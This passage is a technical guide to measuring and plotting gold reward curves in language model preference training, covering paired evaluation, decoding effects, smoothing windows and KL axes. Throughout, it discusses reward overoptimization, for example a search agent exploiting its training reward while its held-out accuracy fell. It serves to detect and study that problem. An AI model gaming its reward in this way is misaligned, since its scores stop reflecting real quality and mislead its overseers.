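Most conclusions from a gold reward curve are about differences, such as whether the reward fell between step 300 and step 400. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts makes the estimates of these differences much more precise. The example below uses invented scores for five prompts.

| Prompt | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Change |
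|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The scores at each checkpoint range over about three points, so each average has a standard error of about 0.5. If A and B had answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.74, and a change of 0.24 would be too small to distinguish from noise. But they answered the same prompts, and the score on every prompt rose by a similar amount, so the standard error of the average change, calculated from the last column, is only 0.07.

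If prompt effects stay constant during training, b_i cancels when two checkpoints' scores on the same prompts are subtracted, and the squared standard error of the difference is 2σ_w²/(mk). With 1,000 prompts and one response each, separate lists would give a standard error of √(2 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045, while a shared list gives √(2 × 0.4/1,000) ≈ 0.028. Using four responses per prompt with the shared list reduces this to 0.014.

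Prompt effects are never exactly constant. A policy may get better at writing stories while getting worse at explaining code, and the average change then depends on how many of the prompts ask for each. Let ω² be the variance, across prompts, of the true change between the checkpoints. The full formula is

SE² = ω²/m + 2σ_w²/(mk)

If both checkpoints have the same σ_b², then ω² = 2σ_b²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their prompt effects. For 1,000 shared prompts and the assumed variances, the standard errors are:

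| Correlation r | k = 1 | k = 4 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant prompt effects) | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| 0 (no better than separate lists) | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

The correlation is probably high between nearby checkpoints from one run, and lower between the initial policy and the end of a long run or between policies trained on different reward models. Extra responses per prompt help most when the correlation is high, because the error that remains with unlimited responses comes entirely from how the change in score varies between prompts.

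The gold scorer's own mistakes don't cancel either if they depend on the response, however many prompts the list contains.

Because all checkpoints share the prompts, they also share much of their error. A list that happens to be easy raises the whole curve by roughly the same amount, so the curve can look smooth while its level is wrong. The shared error also makes separate error bars misleading for comparisons. Suppose two checkpoints score 0.70 and 0.76 on 1,000 prompts, with one response per prompt, and each prompt has the same effect on both checkpoints. Their separate 95% intervals, 0.64 to 0.76 and 0.70 to 0.82, overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.115, excludes zero. Miller therefore recommends publishing the differences with their own standard errors, along with the correlation between the scores.

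### How many prompts are enough

The same variances determine how long the list must be. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference of δ. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, it becomes

m = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ_w²/k)/δ²

If prompt effects are constant across checkpoints, detecting a change of δ = 0.05 takes about 2,500 prompts with one response each, or about 630 with four responses each. If prompt effects have a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints, it takes about 1,000 prompts with four responses each. Halving δ quadruples the number of prompts needed.

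Near the flat peak of the illustrative best-of-n curve, the drop to be detected was only about 0.04. With 1,000 shared prompts, four responses each and constant prompt effects, an experimenter would detect a drop of that size about three times in four. With a fresh batch of 32 rollouts at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, so the experimenter could not reliably detect the drop.

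All of this concerns how accurately an experimenter measures one trained policy. Training again with a different seed could give a different policy, and using more prompts does not reduce that variation.

### Decoding settings

Temperature controls how often a language model samples less likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature makes responses to the same prompt more alike, so it seems like an easy way to reduce noise.

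Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce variance, and gives an example with true-or-false questions. If the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, then at a temperature of 1 the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of 0, the model gives the same answer every time, so the variance within questions is zero. But every question now scores either 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and sampling more responses per question can no longer reduce any of it.

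Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 2/3 at a temperature of 1 and 3/4 at a temperature of 0. Gold reward curves are another reason to keep the temperature at 1, because the KL divergence is usually computed from the policy's unmodified probabilities. A lower temperature would therefore pair the KL of one distribution with the gold reward of another.

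Other settings can matter as much. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine language models on maths problems. Changing the temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, moved it by up to 8. Running one model on five clusters with different hardware gave results up to 8 points apart on a 30-problem test. Decoding noise probably explains some of that gap, but not all of it, because the researchers averaged over several random seeds.

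A generation setting can even reverse which model scores higher. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points above its starting model when both always chose the most likely token, but 23.6 points below it when thinking mode was switched on for both.

Policies often write longer responses as preference training goes on, so a maximum length that never affected the initial policy may cut off many responses at a late checkpoint. The gold reward may then fall for that reason alone. An experimenter can detect this by recording the share of truncated responses at every checkpoint. Chang and colleagues tracked that share in all their reinforcement learning runs and doubled the limit partway through one of them. On a held-out evaluation, such a change would make the earlier and later scores incomparable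 unless the experimenter scored the earlier checkpoints again under the new limit.

### Scoring training rollouts instead

Training already produces rollouts, so scoring them with the gold scorer requires no extra generation. The resulting curve measures something slightly different from a curve on fixed held-out prompts, and it is usually noisier.

Much of the noise arises because algorithms such as GRPO build each training batch from many responses to each of a few prompts. Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts with 16 responses each in their standard batch. With the assumed variances, those 768 responses give a standard error of 0.114, compared with 0.036 for one response to each of 768 different prompts. The next batch has different prompts, so the prompt effects do not cancel when steps are compared.

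The mix of prompts can also change during training. The final recipe of Khatri and colleagues permanently removes a prompt from the training set once the policy has answered it correctly at least 90% of the time. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time on 40% of the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest, for an average of 68%. Removing the easy prompts lowers the average over training rollouts to 50%, although the policy hasn't changed.

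A batch may also come from more than one policy. To keep their hardware busy, Khatri and colleagues sent new weights to the machines generating responses without waiting for those responses to finish. One response could therefore begin under one version of the policy and end under another, and the version being trained could be up to eight updates ahead. Generating all the responses from one saved checkpoint avoids this. Training may also use a higher temperature than evaluation, to keep the rollouts varied.

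Finally, training usually goes through the prompts more than once. From the second pass on, the policy answers prompts it has already trained on, and it may do better on them than on new ones.

In one comparison, Razin and colleagues found this last effect negligible. They trained policies with up to 2.8 billion parameters and evaluated them on both training and test prompts. They call the results "nearly identical" and report only the training-prompt scores. They attribute the match to short training. The policy went through its 8,284 prompts three times, with a small learning rate and a KL penalty.

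To evaluate on training prompts, Razin and colleagues took a fixed list of 500 and sampled ten new responses to each. This matches the held-out procedure except that the policy had seen the prompts. Their result therefore provides little evidence about averages over the training rollouts, where the prompts and the policy also change.

In other experiments, training and held-out scores diverge. Verma trained a search agent whose training reward stayed near 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. These two measures differed in scoring as well as in prompts, because the training reward also rewarded behaviour such as searching. Verma attributes the result to the agent exploiting the reward, not memorising the training questions.

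A higher proxy reward on training prompts than on comparable held-out prompts is a sign of overfitting. Detecting overoptimization also requires a scorer other than the reward model used in training. During the final stage of training, Chang and colleagues scored responses to a separate set of prompts every five steps, but they used the same reward model that supplied the training reward. A rise in those scores shows that the policy's learning carries over to other prompts, but not that its responses are better. To measure real improvement, they used Claude Sonnet 4 as a separate judge. The policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by Claude, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

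Held-out prompts drawn from the training dataset are the right choice for measuring progress on that kind of prompt, but gains on them may not extend to other kinds. Khatri and colleagues drew theirs at random from the training dataset, and in their runs with smaller batches, the held-out score kept improving while results on outside benchmarks stalled. To test whether gains extend further, an experimenter needs a second set of prompts from elsewhere.

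Test problems that researchers have used for years raise a similar worry. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated published models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and averaged each score over ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before reinforcement learning | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| The same model after training with Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |
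| The same model after training with LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |

Both methods gained at least seven points on the 2024 problems and nothing measurable on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. The evidence is only suggestive, because each edition has just 30 problems and the 2025 edition was harder for these models. Researchers can overfit to a test without training on it if they keep the settings that score well on it. The same can happen with a private list of prompts that guides every decision about a run, including which checkpoint to keep, so it is sensible to use a second list for the final measurement.

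### Small and unstable evaluations

Random variation in decoding is enough to make short tests unreliable. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of nine models 20 times with different decoding seeds, the random numbers that determine which tokens a model samples. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with the largest variation on tests of 30 and 40 problems. With 30 independent right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure must be some other measure, perhaps a range. The paper's main results for AIME 2024 stay within that limit, with standard deviations of up to 8.9 points over ten runs.

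Even 5 points is larger than many published improvements. On a 30-problem test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, so Chang and colleagues treat changes of 2.6 and 2.8 points on AIME as meaningless.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for such tests. In the formula, this sets k to 10 but leaves m at 30. If question difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the standard error falls from 9.1 points to 5.8, and unlimited runs would only reduce it to 5.3. Ten runs give a fairly stable score for those 30 problems, but a poor estimate of how the model would do on other problems of the same kind.

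In Verma's example of checkpoint selection, the search agent's checkpoints were first compared on about 36 questions per dataset, where a 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. The leading checkpoint scored 66.7% on a dataset of trivia questions and 41.7% on one of search queries. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The 11-point drop on the trivia questions is equivalent to only four answers out of 36. Some decline was to be expected, because a checkpoint chosen for its high score has usually also been lucky. Closely ranked checkpoints changed places, but the best version of the agent stayed first.

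A longer list of questions did not remove all the variation between evaluations. Verma later evaluated the same agent again, also with 500 questions per dataset, and its average was 23.1%, compared with 30.8% the first time. With that many questions, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Verma lists several possible causes, including a different set of questions, a changed description of the search tool, different rules for extracting answers and a different checkpoint file, but has not established which was responsible. The agent ranked first both times. An experimenter who had scored one checkpoint under the first configuration and the next under the second would have seen a fall of almost eight points with no change in the policy.

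## Smoothing noisy rollout scores with a sliding window

Scoring the training rollouts is the way to draw a gold reward curve that takes the least compute. The experimenter can save the rollouts and score them after training, so the gold scorer takes no memory from the run. But the average of a batch of 32 rollouts has a standard error of 0.177, as calculated earlier, so a curve through the batch averages is too jagged to read. Averaging over neighbouring steps makes the curve readable but also changes its shape.

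### Three kinds of average

Let y(t) be the average gold score of the rollouts at step t, and S(t) the smoothed value.

- Trailing window: S(t) = [y(t) + y(t − 1) + … + y(t − w + 1)] / w
- Centred window, with w = 2k + 1: S(t) = [y(t − k) + … + y(t + k)] / w
- Exponential moving average: S(t) = a S(t − 1) + (1 − a) y(t)

A trailing window uses only past steps, so it works on a live plot. A centred window also uses k later steps, so each smoothed value is available only after those steps finish. Using information from both sides of a point usually makes the centred window more stable and less biased, according to Esri's *How Time Series Smoothing works*, a guide to the company's mapping software.

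The exponential average has no fixed width. Each step keeps a share a of the old average, called the retention, so a batch from j steps ago has weight (1 − a)aʲ, which shrinks but never reaches zero. Many papers instead report α = 1 − a, the weight of the newest batch. The two conventions are easy to confuse, and a value of 0.1 means heavy smoothing if it is α but almost none if it is a.

The two window formulas weight every step equally, which is a mistake if some steps have many more scores than others. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, instead divides the total number of successes in a centred window by the total number of trials. If one step has 10 correct answers out of 10 and the next has 40 out of 100, the average of the two rates is 70%, but the pooled rate is 50/110, or 45%.

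### What a wider window costs

If the batches have independent errors with variance σ², the average of w batches has variance σ²/w. A window of 100 steps therefore reduces the standard error from 0.177 to 0.018. This is lower than the 0.032 from one response to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, because the window contains 3,200 rollouts. But those rollouts come from 100 successive policies, so their average doesn't exactly represent any single policy.

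The batches also have to be independent, but not every step uses a new batch of rollouts. Coste and colleagues collected 256 rollouts at a time and made four passes over them in minibatches of 32. If a step means one minibatch update, each collection lasts 32 steps, so a 100-step window covers only about three collections, or 800 distinct rollouts instead of 3,200. This doubles the standard error to 0.035.

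A trailing window also delays the curve. Suppose the true reward rises by b per step. The batch from j steps ago is then bj too low. The average of j from 0 to w − 1 is (w − 1)/2, so the smoothed value is b(w − 1)/2 too low and equals the true reward from (w − 1)/2 steps earlier. With w = 100, the delay is 49.5 steps. A centred window has no delay on a straight slope, because the errors on the two sides cancel.

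Neither window preserves a peak. Near its top, a smooth curve looks like f(t) = P − c(t − t₀)², where P is the height of the peak, t₀ its position and c its curvature. A centred window at t₀ averages P − cj² for j from −k to k. The average of j² over that range is k(k + 1)/3, which equals (w² − 1)/12, so the window lowers the peak by

c(w² − 1)/12

A trailing window of width w lowers the peak by the same amount as a centered one and also moves it (w − 1)/2 steps to the right. Doubling the width halves the noise variance but roughly quadruples the loss of peak height.

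For an exponential average, let V be the variance of S(t) once the average has settled. Its formula implies V = a²V + (1 − a)²σ², so V = σ²(1 − a)/(1 + a). Setting this equal to σ²/w gives the width of the window that removes the same amount of noise:

w = (1 + a)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 the equivalent window is 19 steps, and with a = 0.99 it is 199. The average age of the data is a/(1 − a), which equals (w − 1)/2, so the delay is also the same as that of a trailing window. But the loss of height is ca/(1 − a)², or c(w² − 1)/4, which is three times that of the equivalent window because very old batches still have small weights.

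*Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing*, a blog post by morganredding, criticises exponential averages as biased and hard to interpret. For the same reduction in noise, a uniform window distorts peaks less than an exponential average but lags just as much on a steady slope, which partly supports the post's argument.

### A slow peak and a sudden collapse

The following table uses the standard error of 0.177 for one batch and covers two peaks. The reward is 0.01 below its maximum 100 steps from the peak when c = 10⁻⁶, and 10 steps from it when c = 10⁻⁴.

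| Window (steps) | Standard error | Delay if trailing | Height lost, c = 10⁻⁶ | Height lost, c = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 2 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| 25 | 0.035 | 12 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 49.5 | 0.0008 | 0.083 |

A 100-step window lowers the slow peak by 0.0008, far less than the remaining noise. If the window is trailing, the peak appears about 50 steps late, but keeping the checkpoint from that later step would lose only 10⁻⁶ × 49.5² ≈ 0.002 in gold reward.

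Suppose the gold reward has been steady at 1.0 and then falls in a straight line to 0.5 over 50 steps. At the end of the fall, a trailing window of 100 steps contains 50 steps at 1.0 and 50 that average about 0.75. The smoothed curve shows about 0.87, although the policy is now at 0.5. If the reward stays there, the curve takes another 99 steps to reach 0.5. Someone who watches only this curve and stops training at the first clear drop will stop well after the gold reward has fallen.

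A centred window of about the same width puts the middle of the fall at the right step but spreads the fall out. The smoothed score has already dropped to 0.87 at the last step before the fall, so the decline appears to start about 50 steps too early. At the end of the fall, the smoothed score is still 0.63. An experimenter who uses this curve to find out what changed in the policy when the reward began to drop will look at the wrong checkpoints.

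The best width depends on the curve. For a centred window at a peak, the expected squared error is approximately σ²/w + (cw²/12)², which is smallest at

w = (36σ²/c²)^(1/5)

With σ = 0.177, this gives about 257 steps for the slow peak and 41 for the fast one. The curvature c is unknown in advance, but because the formula takes a fifth root, a guess that is ten times too large makes the window only 2.5 times too narrow. A collapse has no single curvature, so no fixed width suits a run that contains both a long plateau and a sudden fall. Plotting the raw points behind the smoothed line is a simple safeguard. In the example above, the raw average falls by nearly three standard errors of a single batch, which is easy to see once a few such batches appear in a row.

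A Savitzky–Golay filter preserves peaks better than a plain average does. It fits a low-degree polynomial to the points in each window and takes the polynomial's value at the centre. A quadratic fit reproduces a quadratic peak exactly. For five equally spaced points, it uses the weights −3, 12, 17, 12 and −3, each divided by 35. The variance falls to 0.49σ², compared with 0.2σ² for a plain five-point average, so the filter removes much less noise. Its negative weights can also produce negative values for quantities that cannot go below zero.

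### The ends of the curve

A trailing window has fewer than w steps to average near the start of a run, and a centred window has too few later steps near the end. The most common solution is to shorten the window. At the final step, a centred window of 2k + 1 steps then covers only the last k + 1, which makes it a trailing window with a delay of k/2 steps. For large k, its standard error is about 1.4 times that in the middle of the curve. This is a problem because the final point is often the one reported in a table.

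Some numerical routines fill in zeros where the smoothing window extends past the data. If the gold reward is constant at 0.5, a centred 101-step window then gives about 0.25 at the final step, because only 51 of its 101 values are real. The plot therefore shows a false drop in reward at the end of the run.

An exponential average that starts from zero has the opposite problem. With a = 0.99 and a constant reward of 0.5, it is 0.005 at the first step and 0.32 at the hundredth, which looks like steady learning. Dividing S(t) by 1 − aᵗ, where t is the number of batches so far, removes this bias from the first step onward. The early values are still as noisy as any other short average because they rest on few batches.

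### Waves made of noise

Nearby smoothed points share most of their data. With a window of w steps, two points h steps apart have w − h batches in common, so their errors have a correlation of 1 − h/w. With w = 100, neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.99, and points 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.5. A 500-step run then contains only five non-overlapping windows, however many points are plotted.

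The smoothed curve looks more certain than it is because its error changes little from one step to the next. A trailing average over w steps changes by [y(t) − y(t − w)]/w at each step, where y(t) is the batch score at step t. With w = 100 and a constant true reward, this change has a standard deviation of 0.177 × √2/100 = 0.0025, while the error in the level of the curve is seven times as large. A batch also affects the curve as much when it leaves the window as when it enters. An unusually good batch at step 150 raises the curve there and lowers it at step 250, even if the policy hasn't changed.

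Averaging pure noise in this way produces slow rises and falls that look like real trends. Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect, after Eugen Slutsky and Udny Yule, who described it in the 1920s. In a 1,000-step run with constant true reward, a 100-step average typically varies by roughly 0.08 between its highest and lowest points. The fall in gold reward near the peak of the illustrative best-of-n curve was 0.04. A smoothed plot could easily show a drop of that size in a run without overoptimization, or a random rise could hide a real drop.

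To test a suspected fall, an experimenter can compare the averages of two windows that do not overlap. With 100 steps in each window, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.025, so a fall of 0.04 is 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. With 250 steps in each, the standard error is 0.016, so the same fall is about 2.5 standard errors and would be fairly convincing. The comparison is fair only if the experimenter did not choose the windows by searching the smoothed curve for its highest and lowest stretches.

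Another check is to shuffle the raw batch averages many times, each time smoothing them with the same window and recording the largest fall. If the shuffled data often produce a fall as large as the one in the real curve, the real fall is weak evidence that the reward declined.

### Shaded bands

Plots often show a shaded band around the smoothed line. If the band is the standard deviation of the batch scores in the window, it shows how much single batches vary and does not narrow as the window widens. A confidence band for the average has to use that standard deviation divided by √w, where w is the number of batches in the window. At w = 100, the first band is ten times as wide as the second.

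Dividing by √w still doesn't account for the distortion. At the end of the collapse described above, the standard deviation of the batches in the trailing window is about 0.24, because it includes both the fall and the noise. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.92, but the policy's true average is 0.5. Morganredding recommends drawing a 95% interval around a uniform average and adjusting the window until the interval is narrow enough for a sound comparison. A wide enough window will always produce a narrow interval, but widening the window also averages over increasingly different policies.

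Simulation does not solve either problem. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, trained language models to give emotional support, persuade people to donate and negotiate prices with simulated users. To make the shaded bands in their plots, they drew 50 random numbers per step from a normal distribution with that step's mean and standard deviation, then plotted half the distance between the quartiles on either side of the line. An appendix explains this, but the captions describe "50 independent realizations", which a reader could take for 50 training runs. The bands contain no information about repeated training, and since this half-width is 0.67 standard deviations for a normal distribution, the draws only add random error to a number that a formula gives exactly.

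No band computed from one run can show how a run with another training seed would have turned out.

### Smoothing in logging tools

Researchers often view their runs in software that offers its own smoothing, and the settings can change what they see. Weights & Biases, a service that records and plots training runs, uses a time-weighted exponential average by default, according to its documentation page *Smooth line plots*. An older version of the documentation lists the plain exponential average as the default, designed to match TensorBoard, another common plotting tool. Reproducing a curve therefore requires knowing the smoothing algorithm as well as the tool and its slider value.

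In the time-weighted version, the amount of smoothing depends on the range of the horizontal axis. The published code raises the retention to a power proportional to the gap between two points divided by the axis range. Suppose a chart spans 1,000 steps, with evenly spaced points, and its setting gives a retention of 0.9 per step, equivalent to a 19-step window. If the user adds a 5,000-step run, each step covers a fifth as much of the axis, the retention rises to 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.979, and the equivalent window grows to 95 steps. The first run now looks smoother and has a lower peak, although its data and the slider setting are the same.

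The tool also draws the original data as a faint line behind the smoothed one unless the user turns this off. The faint line may omit some points, because the Weights & Biases *line plot* page lists random sampling as the default and full detail as an option. For a published plot, it is safer to export the scores and smooth them in code that others can read.

Smoothing at the recording stage is harder to notice. In *Did a default smoothing behavior recently get added?*, a thread on the forum of the computing framework Ray, a user found that Bradley–Terry ratings had become much smoother than three weeks earlier. The user first suspected the logger, then traced the smoothing to a recent code change. An exponential average was supposed to be the default but had not been working before the change. An automated reply gives its coefficient as 0.01. If that is the weight of the newest value, the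 equivalent window is 199 iterations and the delay is 99 iterations.

If the retention a is known, an experimenter can recover the original scores y(t) from a complete, uncorrected exponential average S(t) with y(t) = [S(t) − aS(t − 1)]/(1 − a). For example, if the average falls from 0.700 to 0.698 with a = 0.99, the new batch scored 0.5, which is 0.2 below the previous average. At this retention, the formula also multiplies rounding errors by up to about 200, so it needs smoothed scores saved to several decimal places.

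The delay that smoothing adds can lead to a bad decision. In the forum thread *Explanation for use of `debias_loss`*, a user of the fast.ai library compared two plots from a tool that helps choose a learning rate by increasing it during a short training run. The raw loss was lowest at a learning rate of about 0.2, but its exponential average was lowest at about 2.0. Because the tool multiplies the learning rate by a constant factor at each step, a modest delay in steps became a tenfold error in the learning rate. The library's course advised users to find the minimum and then choose a value about ten times smaller, and the user wondered whether this advice compensated for the delay.

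### Reporting in recent papers

Smoothing methods vary widely, even among papers that describe them. Ma and colleagues give a formula for their centred window, which covers three steps for rewards and five for losses and shortens at the ends of the curve. A three-step window barely changes a 250-step curve and removes little noise. On the donation task, where a dialogue scores 1 if the simulated user commits to donating and 0 otherwise, each training step starts from ten scenarios. If each point on the curve averages ten dialogues, its standard error is about 0.16, which the window reduces only to 0.09.

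They summarise each run by averaging the last 50 smoothed points. The full method scores 0.462 on the donation task, and a version without information about the simulated user's mental state scores 0.448. Under the same assumption about the points, 50 steps contain 500 dialogues, and the difference of 0.014 has a standard error of about 0.03, so on its own it is too small to distinguish from noise. The full method is also ahead on the other two tasks, by 0.016 and 0.018, which makes a small real advantage more plausible.

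Chang and colleagues plot the training reward and the held-out score with raw values in a light colour and a five-step moving average in a dark one. The checkpoint they released came from iteration 29, so five steps is a substantial part of the run. They evaluated the held-out score every five steps, so a window of five training steps would contain a single evaluation, while a window of five evaluations would span 20 steps. It is unclear from the caption which window the held-out curve uses, but readers can compare the curve with the raw values to judge how much the averaging has changed.

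Another approach is to show the course of training with smoothed curves and compare final results using raw scores. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares GRPO with a new method that penalises each update for moving too far from a recent copy of the policy. The models were trained on maths problems with automatically checked answers. The paper's curves are exponential averages with α = 0.10 or 0.20, and a table gives unsmoothed checkpoint accuracies on eight benchmarks.

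They report, from smoothed curves, that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates with their method and about 640 with GRPO. If α is the weight of the newest value, smoothing with α = 0.10 delays a curve by about nine updates. Both curves have that delay, and it is small compared with the gap of 440 updates, so smoothing cannot explain the result. Smoothing could matter more for their benchmark curves, which use α = 0.20 and are therefore delayed by four points. If each point is an evaluation, that delay is four times the number of training updates between evaluations.

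Raychev and colleagues leave most of their gold curves unsmoothed and connect the ratings from every tenth step with straight lines. This shows changes that an average would hide. For example, the two policies compared earlier at step 460, one trained by a specially trained judge and the other by an off-the-shelf version, rank in the opposite order at step 450.

| Judge that trained the policy | Gold Elo at step 450 | Gold Elo at step 460 | Average |
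|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained | 577 | 501 | 539 |
| Off-the-shelf | 414 | 542 | 478 |

Averaging just two checkpoints puts the specially trained judge back in the lead. The raw points show more accurately how unstable the ranking is, but readers may read too much into a single crossing, which Raychev and colleagues warn is not a significant result. The averages hide the crossing and give a somewhat steadier ranking. Showing both would serve readers best.

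The same paper does smooth the KL divergence in one experiment, which varied how strongly training held the policy near its starting point. It applied a Savitzky–Golay filter before saving the values, and some of the saved values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues suggest that this kind of processing can produce negative values. For example, if five successive measurements are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.35, the five-point filter gives −3 × 0.35/35 = −0.03 at the centre. Because only the processed values remain, Raychev and colleagues caution against reading precise KL limits from the plots.

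Coste and colleagues, who ran the best-known ensemble experiments, do not mention a window or any other smoothing for their PPO curves. The guide to their published code, *llm optimization*, does not mention smoothing either. According to the guide, the gold scorer evaluates the saved outputs after training, and users can plot the results against steps or KL divergence. Readers would have to rerun the experiment to find out whether smoothing had removed a short dip from one of these curves. However, smoothing is unlikely to have created the advantage they report for ensembles. An average flattens sharp peaks more than gentle ones, so it would tend to hide overoptimization in the runs with a single reward model, where the decline was larger.

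Their best-of-n curves are smooth for a different reason. They generated one pool of N responses per prompt and averaged over every possible subset of size n, because drawing new responses for every n would be wasteful. To calculate this average without listing the subsets, sort the pool from lowest to highest proxy reward. The response in position i has the highest proxy reward in C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets, where C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from p, so its gold reward gets the weight C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n).

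Suppose a pool has four responses, with gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 in order of increasing proxy reward. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which give an average gold reward of 0.53. The values for n = 1, 3 and 4 are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.30, so four responses are enough to produce a smooth-looking curve that rises and then falls.

Unlike a sliding window, this method has no delay and does not flatten the peak, because the estimate for each n is correct on average. But neighbouring points still share data, so a smooth curve does not show that the estimates are precise. The estimates also depend on fewer responses as n grows. At the left end of the curve, each one averages thousands of responses per prompt. The response with the highest proxy reward has weight n/N, where N is the pool size, so with the code's default pool of 12,600 responses, it has 99% of the weight at n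 = 12,500. The right end of the curve, where overoptimization would appear, therefore depends almost entirely on one response per prompt.

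## Choosing the horizontal axis and lining up runs

Researchers usually plot gold reward against training steps, KL divergence from the initial policy, or proxy reward.

### Steps, KL divergence and proxy reward

Plotting against training steps helps an experimenter decide how long to train and which checkpoint to keep. It is less useful for comparing methods, because a step moves some policies much further than others. Coste and colleagues trained most of their policies for 3,000 PPO steps, but used 6,000 with their 1.3-billion-parameter reward models because those policies improved more slowly. At step 3,000, those policies would have looked worse partly because they had been optimised less.

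Plotting gold reward against KL divergence shows how much reward a policy has gained for a given divergence from its initial policy, regardless of how fast it trained. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, therefore grows roughly in proportion to steps, so a √KL axis resembles a step axis with a different scale for each run.

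KL is a poor measure for comparing different optimization methods. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the initial policy, so its KL grows only logarithmically with n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that it took far more KL than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimize. So if gold reward peaks at 20 nats under PPO and at 4 nats under best-of-n, that isn't evidence that PPO is more robust.

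KL also counts changes that don't affect reward. If a policy learns to begin every response with a phrase that the initial policy used once in 150 responses, this alone adds log 150 ≈ 5 nats, even if the phrase changes neither reward model's score.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward shows how much of an apparent improvement is real. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n and PPO curves looked much more alike on this axis. PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

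This axis needs a common unit. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted preference probabilities matched the gold scorer's as closely as possible. Ensembles complicate this further because the minimum of several scores is never above their mean. Response A in the earlier example has a proxy reward of 0.90 under the mean and 0.20 under the minimum, so switching between them moves it along the axis even though the text is the same.

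### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues also trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would.

The illustrative reinforcement learning curve shows how the axis affects the interpretation. Suppose a run without a penalty moves steadily to d = 8 by step 1,000, while a penalty holds a second run at d = 4 from step 500. At step 1,000 the first run's gold reward is 0.67 and the second's is 0.89, so on a step axis the penalty seems to have prevented overoptimization. On a KL axis, however, both runs lie on the same curve, and the first run also scores 0.89 at step 500.

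The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

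### Estimating KL from samples

Let L be the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_init(y)] between the current and initial policies for a whole response y. Experimenters estimate KL, the average of L over the current policy's responses, from samples, because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible response. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators, each averaged over the samples:

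- Plain log-ratio: k₁ = L
- Half-squared log-ratio: k₂ = L²/2
- Schulman's third estimator: k₃ = e^(−L) − 1 + L

Suppose the initial policy picks either of two words with probability 0.5, and the trained policy picks the first word 90% of the time. The true KL is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the policy picks the first word | Value if it picks the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
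| k₂ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k₃ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The plain log-ratio, L = log(π/π_init), is unbiased, but its average over a small sample can be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. The half-squared form, L²/2, is never negative but is biased. The third estimator, L + e^(−L) − 1, is never negative and is unbiased. The added term e^(−L) − 1 averages zero because e^(−L) is the ratio π_init/π, which averages 1 over the current policy's responses.

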